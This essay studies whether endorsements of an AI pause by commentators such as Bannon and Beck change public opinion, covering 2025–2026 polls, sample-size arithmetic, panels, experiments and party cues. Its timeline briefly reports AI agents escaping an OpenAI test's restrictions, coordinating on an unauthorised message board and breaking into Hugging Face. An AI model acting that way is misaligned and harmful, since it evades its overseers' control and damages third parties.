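# Do commentators' endorsements of an AI pause change public opinion, and how do campaigns tailor their messages?

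## Who has called for an AI pause, and the terms needed to study their influence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They include the right-wing American commentators Steve Bannon, who was a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, and Glenn Beck, a broadcaster who co-founded Blaze Media. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose research underlies much of today's AI.

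Here, a commentator is a person known for giving political opinions in the media, and an endorsement is a public statement by a named person in favour of a policy. An endorsement can make news without changing anyone's mind. In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, a Reuters report from the day of the launch, Dastin suggested that Bannon's support might reflect growing unease about AI among the populist right. On that reading, Bannon was following his audience's opinion, whereas campaigners usually hope a commentator will change it.

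### A conditional prohibition and a timed pause

The one-sentence statement calls for the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The text appears in the institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026.

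In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter requesting a timed pause, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A timed pause ends on a set date unless somebody wins an extension, whereas a conditional prohibition continues until those who want to build show that its conditions have been met. It is unclear how they would show this, because the sentence does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support would count as strong. One person could sign it expecting a delay of a few years, and another expecting a permanent prohibition.

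The two also differ in scope. From here on, "pause" means a halt to developing more advanced AI in general, for a set time or until conditions are met. The 2025 statement concerns only superintelligence. Hardin presents the signatories as wanting controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". The signatories themselves describe the request differently. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which counted more than 50,000 signatures, used the word "moratorium".

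By signing, Beck therefore endorsed a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. It would be a mistake to count this as endorsing a pause, because a person can want superintelligence forbidden and still want companies to release new chatbots next year.

### What happened between the statement and December 2026

Bannon's hostility to the AI companies was older than the statement. In June 2025 Salon quoted him on *War Room* calling AI the most radical transformation in human history, in the hands of "the most irresponsible people", and concluding: "It must be stopped." The White House was already on the other side. In October 2025, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had just attacked an Anthropic executive for warning of AI's risks, and accused the company of "fear-mongering". (The Future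 of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher, which Transformer disclosed.) The main events since then are these:

- 4 March 2026: the institute and a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It has 33 principles, by the count in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), among them that humans must remain in charge of AI and that people should keep their agency and liberty. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, adds two more demands, to avoid concentrations of power and to hold companies accountable.
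- July 2026: AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the restrictions of an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to figures in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, exchanging about 70,000 messages in a week, and some 700 joined the attack.
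- 10 August: Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of three leading AI companies urging them to pause. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he told them.
- 3 September: Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. He wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has not become law.
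- The week of 7 September: Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade".
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, quotes him asking for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk replied: "Dario is right."
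- 14 September: Trump called AI risk a hoax in a series of posts. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described the attack as personal.
- 15 September: Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the institute organised. A day later Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, as Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported.
- 21 November: Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported a call by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks to pause the training of the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state".

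The people on this list who sound like allies were asking for different things. Sanders wants an immediate halt, plus a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it. Amodei wants a slower pace rather than a halt, through cooperation among companies and regulation by governments. Readers can't tell what each one endorsed from a headline that puts them all under "calls for a pause."

A bill, a resignation, an essay by a chief executive and a presidential counter-attack all happened within two weeks in September. If Americans' views shifted that month, Bannon's speech is only one of several possible causes, and probably not the one most people heard about.

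### Commentators for and against since September

Much of the argument on the right against an AI slowdown has been about China. On 10 September, the conservative radio host Buck Sexton warned in The Clay Travis and Buck Sexton Show's *Will AI Destroy Humanity Like Skynet in Terminator?* (2026) that asking America to slow down could have major consequences while China kept developing its own AI. Ben Shapiro, another conservative host, raised China and the dangers of regulation on CNN. This account of his appearance comes from Sam J.'s *Totally CLUELESS* (15 September 2026), published on Twitchy, a partisan site that clearly sided with him.

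Bannon and Sanders both want AI restrained, but they disagree about how the United States should deal with China. They spoke about an hour apart on the same stage at the Assembly on 15 September. Bannon wanted the United States to first "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and access to American technology, and then turn to restrictions at home. He said the president would have to act because Congress would take too long. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping.

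Conservative magazines are also divided. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) argued on 10 September for regulation and security measures instead of a ban. Six days later Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an essay for The American Conservative, called a political response increasingly urgent. He mocked the White House and its supporters for settling on "beat China" as their "master rationale", and for blaming doubts about AI on effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a following in the Bay Area. Both writers want the government to act, but PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that Trump rejected calls for greater oversight altogether.

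On 4 August, Blaze Media published *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), in which Beck expressed alarm at Altman's remark that humanity was now "in the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to become unpredictable. A month later, in the same outlet's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, Chapados (2026) allowed that the bill might please critics of AI but suspected "a classic case of bloated leftism". Yet Beck, who co-founded Blaze Media, had signed a call to prohibit the same technology that the bill would ban. It is not clear from one article whether Sanders's name or the details of the bill caused the suspicion.

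Some hosts have warned about AI without endorsing any policy. Will Cain of Fox asked on 14 September, in Fox News Radio's *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?* (2026), whether the industry's alarms were a coordinated effort to consolidate control. By 23 November, in Fox News Radio's *The Man Building Our AI Future Just Said Something Terrifying* (2026), he thought people were sleepwalking into *The Matrix*. His tone had changed markedly, but listeners frightened by his warning would not have heard in it a call to pause AI.

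Critics of the industry outside the right have disagreed about when to pause. Dean Obeidallah, a left-leaning host on SiriusXM radio, wrote sympathetically about Sanders's letter on 16 August in *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity* (2026). He admitted that he was no expert and relied on a guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wants companies to build narrow tools for particular problems and not pursue superintelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, objected in early September after Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) quoted his description of the Hugging Face agents as evidence for an immediate halt. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?", and argued that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover".

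Patel's argument is about when a pause would be most useful. He would support one to ensure that the systems about to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, were well monitored, aligned with human aims and able to align their successors. He argues that a halt without such a purpose would use up political effort too early, be hard to sustain worldwide, and let computing infrastructure pile up in the meantime. As of September 2026, he accepts the danger but opposes a pause, though his position could change.

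The calls have continued on the left. On 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported new ones after a warning from Meta's AI chief, and quoted a congresswoman asking how many more engineers would have to speak up. All of these statements are about AI itself, so we don't have to extrapolate from another issue. But none comes with a measurement of what the audience thought before and after.

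### One invented endorsement

Suppose Dana Holt, an imaginary conservative radio host, tells her listeners, "No company should build a stronger AI until parents know it is safe for their children. Congress should pause it now."

Holt is the messenger, the person or body the audience sees as the source of a message. If a campaign group buys advertising time and plays the clip under its own logo, some viewers will see Holt as the source and others will see the group.

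Holt's words may also work as a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leaders stand that people may use instead of studying the issue. The cue is indirect because Holt holds no office, but a Republican listener might reason that if she wants a pause, it is acceptable for Republicans to want one. The same listener may have heard a conflicting cue from Trump, the party's leader, who called the whole thing a hoax. Bannon is harder to classify than Holt because he is a commentator who used to work in the White House.

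A message's frame is the aspect of the issue it stresses, and Holt's frame is children. She could have asked for the same pause by talking about human extinction, or about jobs, as Sanders did at the Assembly when he warned of tens of millions of job losses. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, such as grocery prices or immigration, whichever side they are on.

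Suppose a campaign sends churchgoing parents Holt's clip and sends factory workers a new clip of a union electrician talking about jobs. Changing the messenger, frame or wording to suit a particular audience is called tailoring. Each group is a segment, a set of people grouped by similar attitudes or characteristics. If the electrician's clip does better, the campaign will not know why, because the two clips had different speakers, subjects and audiences.

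### What Holt's endorsement could change

Most obviously, an endorsement could move some listeners from opposing a pause to favouring one. Fewer people may be open to this change than campaigners suppose, because many were uneasy before any commentator spoke. A Pew survey that Salon cited in June 2025 found majorities in both parties worried that regulation would be too weak. Holt could persuade almost none of her radio audience simply because most of them already partly agreed with her.

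Holt might still raise the issue's salience, or how important her listeners consider it. A listener who has always favoured a pause but considered it a low priority may telephone a senator about it after a week of her programmes. A survey that measures only support or opposition would record no change in this person. Conversely, someone can come to support a pause and tell a pollster so, but never think about it again.

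The third possible effect is on what politicians feel free to say, which could change even if no voter's opinion does. A Republican senator with private doubts about AI might hear Holt, notice that her audience has not turned against her, and decide that speaking up is safe. In September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, despite the president's posts, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Bannon's and Beck's example may have made it easier for them to speak, but so may Amodei's essay, the break-in at Hugging Face or their own constituents. Being willing to talk to a reporter is also a smaller step than voting for a pause.

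## How to measure support for a pause and tell whether an endorsement changed it

Crediting Bannon or Beck with changing opinion requires knowing how many people wanted AI halted before either man signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned, gives a fair idea. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just over two weeks before the signing, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". So a majority already favoured a pause, at least when a pollster described one to them.

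### What the 2025 surveys measured

Nearly three-quarters of the same adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, and the two figures add up to so far above 100% that at least a third of the sample must have supported both. Someone might sensibly want a halt now and slow progress later. But many may have approved of anything that sounded cautious, in which case the two-thirds figure reflects general worry more than a settled wish for a pause.

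The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for a prohibition and titled its summary *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A sponsor's opinion can influence which questions people hear and in what order, though it doesn't make anyone's answer false. Respondents also judged whether "potential extinction of humanity" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. If they did so before the question about a pause, as the order of the published results suggests, extinction was fresh in their minds when they answered it.

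A poll from two months earlier found almost the same level of support. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The firm told respondents that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure. The phrase "some experts have proposed" is itself a small endorsement, because it tells respondents that experts support the idea. To measure its effect, a pollster would have to omit it for a random half of the sample.

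Another survey that October asked about AI in general and found more favourable views. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI. About half rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. The survey's description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and services that recommend films. Someone could support research on those and still want companies to stop short of superhuman machines, so the two October surveys are compatible.

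### A ban, a pause or safeguards

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a single survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI for policymakers and the press. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. Voters had to choose between pairs of policies. One option, headed "Ban", would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until further research proved that they would be safe. Despite the heading, that is a pause in the sense used here.

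Voters preferred the ban to "No regulation", which would leave users alone responsible for illegal activity, by 63% to 17%. But they preferred "Regulatory guardrails" to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same people answered both questions consecutively, and the ban was practically identical in both, so only the alternative differed.

The guardrails option would have required companies to adopt safety measures that, among other things, prevented AI "from evading human control". A voter who took this at face value had little reason to choose a ban, since guardrails would keep AI under control without halting anything. Campaigners for a pause would object that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such control. The question didn't mention this, and the 66% might well shrink if it did.

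In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them", which is close to what Bannon and Beck signed. A campaigner could therefore accurately report that 82%, 63% or 21% of the same 1,007 people favoured holding AI back. The 82% is the weakest guide of the three to what voters would choose, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a reasonable-sounding sentence and gave up nothing by agreeing.

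In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, the institute interprets support for the ban mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated. Answers to its questions about local data centres support this. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban construction. When the alternative included guardrails, 38% did, although the ban was worded identically. The institute's interpretation seems right, but it applies to voters who hear both options, and a radio host who endorses a pause doesn't usually offer listeners a well-drafted alternative.

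Opponents of a pause often raise competition with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even when the question said these might mean giving up America's lead in AI. The company found similar support in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep that lead and slow China down.

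This was a choice about regulation, though, and a pause could shrink the United States' lead far more than a set of rules would. The April result therefore doesn't show that most Americans would accept falling behind China for the sake of a pause. A pollster would need to ask whether they would support a pause if it meant falling behind China.

### The newest polls

Support for a pause still looked high in September 2026. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% backed its temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reported the result the week after the bill was announced. On 18 September, CBS News reported in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans wanted to slow AI development "but not stop it".

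From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, whose members are picked at random rather than volunteering to join. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

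These results are compatible, because a person can think AI is moving too fast, approve of a pause when given a description of a bill, and still prefer slowing down to stopping. Asking whether AI is moving "too fast" is therefore a poor substitute for asking about a pause. Amodei, who asked for a slower pace, would presumably answer "too fast", and so would Sanders.

Two Bryson Gillette polls can't show whether support for restraint has fallen, because the firm asked different groups different questions. In October 2025, it found that nearly two-thirds of adults supported a pause. It polled again before the 2026 midterm elections, and on 30 October *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

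### How low AI ranks

The polls so far measure which side people take. Salience, or how important people consider the issue, is much lower. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

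In the whole sample, 27% thought AI would probably end humanity, and a quarter thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% of the sample, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, who did put AI in their top two. Among all voters, the share was about one in seventeen. Expecting extinction apparently made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue.

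The poll predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the events of September, so its finding that 6% of voters put AI near the top of the list may be out of date. Still, it suggests that a commentator like Holt, the imaginary radio host, could do more for her cause by making supporters care than by finding new ones, since two-thirds already favour a pause.

### Comparing two separate polls

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in August and finds that 62% support a pause. The commentator Holt then endorses one, and in October the pollster interviews a different 1,000 people and finds 66% support. Holt's producers announce that she raised support by 4 percentage points.

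Chance alone could have done it. Each poll reaches a different random set of people, and the error in the difference between them has a typical size, the standard error, of

√(2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points.

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided, which is the most cautious assumption. Researchers conventionally treat a change as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 4.4 points here. With support around 65%, the threshold is 4.2 points, so Holt's 4 points still fall short.

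Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. This weighting gives 1,000 interviews the precision of a smaller, unweighted sample. In a University of Pennsylvania survey discussed below, weighting raised the variance by a factor of 1.67. The same factor would raise the threshold for Holt's two polls from 4.4 to about 5.7 points.

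Clearing the threshold is also partly luck. If opinion had truly risen by 4.4 points, two polls of 1,000 would show a significant rise only about half the time. Researchers therefore usually aim for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real change of a given size in four attempts out of five. The number of people needed in each poll is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the change written as a proportion, so that 2 points is 0.02. Detecting 2 points takes about 9,800 people per poll, or nearly 20,000 interviews in all.

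An endorsement would probably change the national figure by much less than 2 points. Let Holt be very persuasive, and say that people who hear her become 6 points more likely to support a pause. She reaches 10% of the public. By the time of the second poll, half the effect has worn off. The national change is then

6 points × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.3 points.

To detect it, the pollster would need about 436,000 people in August and the same number in October. The sample size formula divides by the square of the change, so detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many people.

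| True difference in support | People needed in each poll or group, at 80% power |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 1,090 |
| 4 points | 2,450 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 0.6 points | 109,000 |
| 0.3 points | 436,000 |

Failing to find a change in national polls is therefore no evidence that Holt was ineffective. By the same arithmetic, if two ordinary polls show a 6-point jump after a commentator speaks, she is unlikely to be the main cause, because she would have had to reach almost everybody.

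Salience, measured as the share of people who name AI as a top issue, is a little easier to track than support for a pause, because answers vary less when nearly everyone gives the same one. Two polls of about 1,200 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in salience from 6% to 9%. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point rise in support from around half, each poll would need about 4,400 people.

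All this assumes that the same pollster asks the same question both times, which often hasn't happened. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a May poll by The Economist and YouGov that put the figure above 70%. The AP-NORC figure for late September was 64%. Treated as a single trend, these results from different pollsters would mean that alarm rose in the spring and then subsided during a month of warnings, resignations and bills.

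More likely, the pollsters differ. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, for instance, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of the three substantive answers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and concluded that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a critical gap.

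Even two very large, identical polls could show only that opinion changed between August and October. Anything else that happened in those weeks could also have caused the change.

### Interviewing the same people twice

In a panel, researchers interview the same people more than once. This removes much of the chance error, because the second sample can't happen to contain more worried people than the first. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them again in June and July.

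The center calculated each change in two ways. It compared the full samples as though they were separate polls and found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area had risen by 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). It also compared each person's two answers and found a rise of 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). The second interval is about a quarter narrower. The center would have needed nearly twice as many people to get the same precision from separate polls.

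People had turned against data centres near their homes, but the result was less clear for AI regulation, the question closest to a pause. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. The average change for individuals was 3.4 points, but the interval ran from slightly below zero to 7.1, so opinion may not have moved at all. People also did not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

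A panel can also help a researcher work out why opinion changed. In the first interview, the researcher can ask which programmes people follow. If support for a pause then rises among Holt's listeners but not among similar conservatives who never hear her, Holt's claim to have caused the rise becomes more plausible.

The sample is again too small. In a panel of 5,000, only 500 people would have heard Holt, given a reach of 10%. With the precision of the Annenberg panel's question on regulation, the gap between them and everyone else would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. For the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap would have to be nearly 9 points. Three points of Holt's original 6-point effect remain, so the researcher would probably miss it.

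She would also have to question her comparison, because nobody assigned people to Holt's programme at random. Holt's listeners may follow other hosts who talk about AI, or have children old enough to use chatbots, and either could change their views without Holt's influence. A first interview about AI may even make people notice the subject more afterwards. A panel can show well who changed and can rule out some explanations, but it can't separate Holt's influence from everything else that affects her listeners.

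### Survey experiments and the difference between words and speaker

Random assignment solves that problem. In a survey experiment, a computer randomly decides who hears a clip of Holt, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, party, anxiety and listening habits. If 1,090 people in each group are enough to detect a 6-point difference, the experiment costs little more than two ordinary polls. It costs much less than tracking opinion nationwide because everyone in the first group hears the clip, and the researcher asks for their views before the effect can fade.

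But comparing people who heard Holt with people who heard nothing would mix the effect of her argument about children's safety with the effect of Holt being the one to make it. The argument might have worked as well from a stranger.

In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) found a way to separate the effect of a message from the effect of who delivers it. They studied presidents speaking about immigration, so the results apply to commentators on AI only by analogy. In October and November 2020, they recruited 13,099 Democrats and Republicans online. Some heard Barack Obama or Donald Trump deliver part of a real speech. Others heard an actor read the same words, without learning which president had spoken them, and a control group heard nothing. The study used one pro-immigrant and one anti-immigrant excerpt from each president.

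Afterwards everyone answered 16 questions about immigration, which the researchers averaged into an index from 0 to 1. The logic of the comparison is simple:

total effect = (actor compared with silence) + (president compared with actor)

The first term is the effect of the words and the second is what the speaker adds. To make the two parts sum exactly, the researchers worked with logarithms. If C, A and S stand for the average index in the control group, the actor's audience and the president's audience, then

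ln[(1 + S) ÷ (1 + C)] = ln[(1 + A) ÷ (1 + C)] + ln[(1 + S) ÷ (1 + A)].

The presidents' speeches moved beliefs roughly 2% to 8% toward the speech's position in seven of eight comparisons. In most cases, the words alone accounted for most of the shift. The speeches were emotional and contained hardly any evidence, yet both Democrats and Republicans shifted their beliefs when an actor read them aloud.

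The speaker made an additional difference only when a president spoke against his own party's usual position to his own supporters. Trump's pro-immigrant speech changed Republicans' beliefs by 6.9%, and 60% of that change came from knowing the speaker was Trump. Obama's anti-immigrant speech changed Democrats' beliefs by 7.6%, and 44% of that change came from knowing the speaker was Obama.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a model in which the speaker's influence depends on the product of two quantities:

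surprise × relative reliability

Surprise is one minus the probability that a listener who heard only the words would attribute them to the speaker. Relative reliability is how much more the words change the listener's belief when that speaker says them than when anyone else does. If either is zero, the speaker adds nothing, as when a trusted speaker repeats a familiar line (no surprise) or when nobody trusts a surprising speaker (no reliability).

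To test whether people were surprised, the researchers asked those who heard the actor to guess which president had given the speech. They guessed wrong most often for Obama's anti-immigrant excerpt and Trump's pro-immigrant one, as they should have if the model is right. The researchers also played some people each president's speech pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, to check whether simply hearing Obama or Trump changed views on immigration. They found no sign that it did.

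If the model holds for commentators, Bannon's signature should have added little support among regular listeners to *War Room*, who had heard him say months before that AI "must be stopped". A host who had long defended technology companies would have more influence if she changed her mind. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI with these two men.

The experiment was meant to isolate the effect of the words, but it may not have done so fully. The researchers introduced the actor's version as "an excerpt of a presidential speech read by an actor", so listeners knew the words were a president's, and respect for the office may have influenced their response. A Holt experiment would need an actor to read a script that isn't attributed to anyone.

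Suppose such an experiment found 62% support for a pause in the silent group, 66% among those who heard the actor and 68% among those who heard Holt. Holt's clip would have raised support by 6 points, 4 from the argument and 2 from Holt herself. A campaign deciding whether to pay for Holt or an unknown announcer needs to know about that 2-point difference, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people in each group. An experiment large enough to show that the clip raises support can easily be too small to show that Holt adds to the effect.

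Survey experiments have another problem that adding respondents won't fix. Participants pay attention to a message that many would skip in ordinary life, and they answer within minutes of seeing it. Afrouzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how long the changes lasted. Participants also don't hear opposing messages, such as Trump calling the whole thing a hoax that same evening. The 6 points in the Holt example are therefore the clip's effect under good conditions. Estimating a national effect requires separate estimates of how many people she reaches and how quickly they forget her message.

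### Field experiments

A field experiment also uses random assignment, but in ordinary life. Researchers can't randomly withhold Holt's broadcast from people who already tune in, but a campaign can buy online advertising for the clip and randomly choose which voters or towns get it. Researchers then survey both groups, preferably under another name and some weeks later, so that people don't connect the questions with the advertisement.

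Unlike the other designs, this one can attribute a lasting change to the campaign's use of Holt's endorsement. But chosen voters who don't watch the clip dilute the measured effect. If only one in ten watches it, a 6-point effect shrinks to 0.6 points across the group, and the researchers need about 109,000 people on each side. If half the effect then fades before the survey, they are back to needing 436,000 on each side.

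Researchers can spend less by recruiting only people who are willing to watch, then showing half of them Holt's endorsement and the other half an unrelated advertisement. Because the comparison includes only people who watched one or the other, non-viewers don't dilute the effect. About a thousand people in each group may be enough if researchers measure the effect soon after viewing. The results apply only to people willing to watch.

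Researchers can also record what people do. Larsen and colleagues (2022), cited by Afrouzi and colleagues, found that a video of Trump recommending the Covid vaccine on Fox News raised vaccination rates. For a pause, researchers might count calls to a senator's office or signatures on a petition. These counts would also include supporters who always agreed with Holt and have only now decided to act.

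Even a successful field experiment wouldn't establish what effect Holt's original broadcast had. Participants may already have heard about her endorsement, and those who don't get the advertisement may hear about it from neighbours who do. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

### Crediting one voice for September 2026

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. Bannon had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, so an admirer could claim that his speech had raised public concern about AI.

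That leaves out the other events of the fortnight. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) mention the industry leaders' call for a slowdown, Trump's opposition and the fight over data centres in the election campaigns. A poll taken afterwards reflects the combined effects of all of these, and more interviews would not separate them.

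Some of the rise also began before the speech. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If concern was already rising, one would have expected a higher figure in late September even without a speech.

Opinion may not have jumped in September on every measure. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's at the end of September, though this is weak evidence of stability because the pollsters were different. Even if opinion stayed level, Bannon may still have had an effect, because Trump's posts could have pushed some of the same Republicans the other way.

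A serious case that Bannon's speech changed opinion would require interviews from before and after the 15th, both with his listeners and with similar conservatives who don't follow him. If the listeners' views shifted within a day or two and the others' didn't, the month's other events would be a less convincing explanation. Randomly assigning people to hear the speech or not would have been better, but it is too late to do that.

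### Generalising from the people who turned up

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. The talk lasted about 13 minutes, and a moderated conversation with some counterarguments and a question session filled most of the next hour. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. Kestin, the moderator, and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

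About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before-and-after answers of 89. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

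The lack of a control group matters less over an evening than it would over a month, because little else can have happened to these people between the two surveys. The event very probably caused the change in their answers, but it is less certain that their beliefs changed as much. Kestin and Soares say that people who had just sat through the talk may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

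Applying the 6 points to the public would be a bigger mistake, because the audience had chosen to attend an evening lecture with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares list self-selection among their limitations, yet they conclude that such events can meaningfully shift how people see the risk, "particularly among newcomers to the topic".

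The newcomers were 15 people curious enough to attend. A factory worker who meets the same argument in a 30-second advertisement is also a newcomer, but he didn't choose the subject, won't hear an hour of discussion and may not like the speaker. The Harvard survey covered how likely respondents thought disaster was and how much priority it deserved, but not whether they wanted a pause. Someone can leave a lecture more frightened and still think, as Dwarkesh Patel does, that halting now would make things worse.

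## How party leaders' positions move their supporters

When people learn where a party or its leader stands, they tend to move towards the position of the party they prefer and away from that of the party they dislike. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments support this. None of the experiments described below is about AI, so they apply to an AI pause only by analogy. Many also test the effect of a president's position, and a president probably influences his supporters more than a podcast host influences listeners.

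### Two explanations of why cues work

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a party leader's position may move supporters. In the inference model, the position saves them the effort of studying an issue. A Republican who has never studied AI policy but trusts Trump's judgement can treat Trump's opposition to a pause as evidence that a pause is a bad idea. In the identity model, he learns from Trump's opposition what loyal Republicans think, and may want to think the same. He would then have a reason to agree with Trump even if he thought Trump knew nothing about AI.

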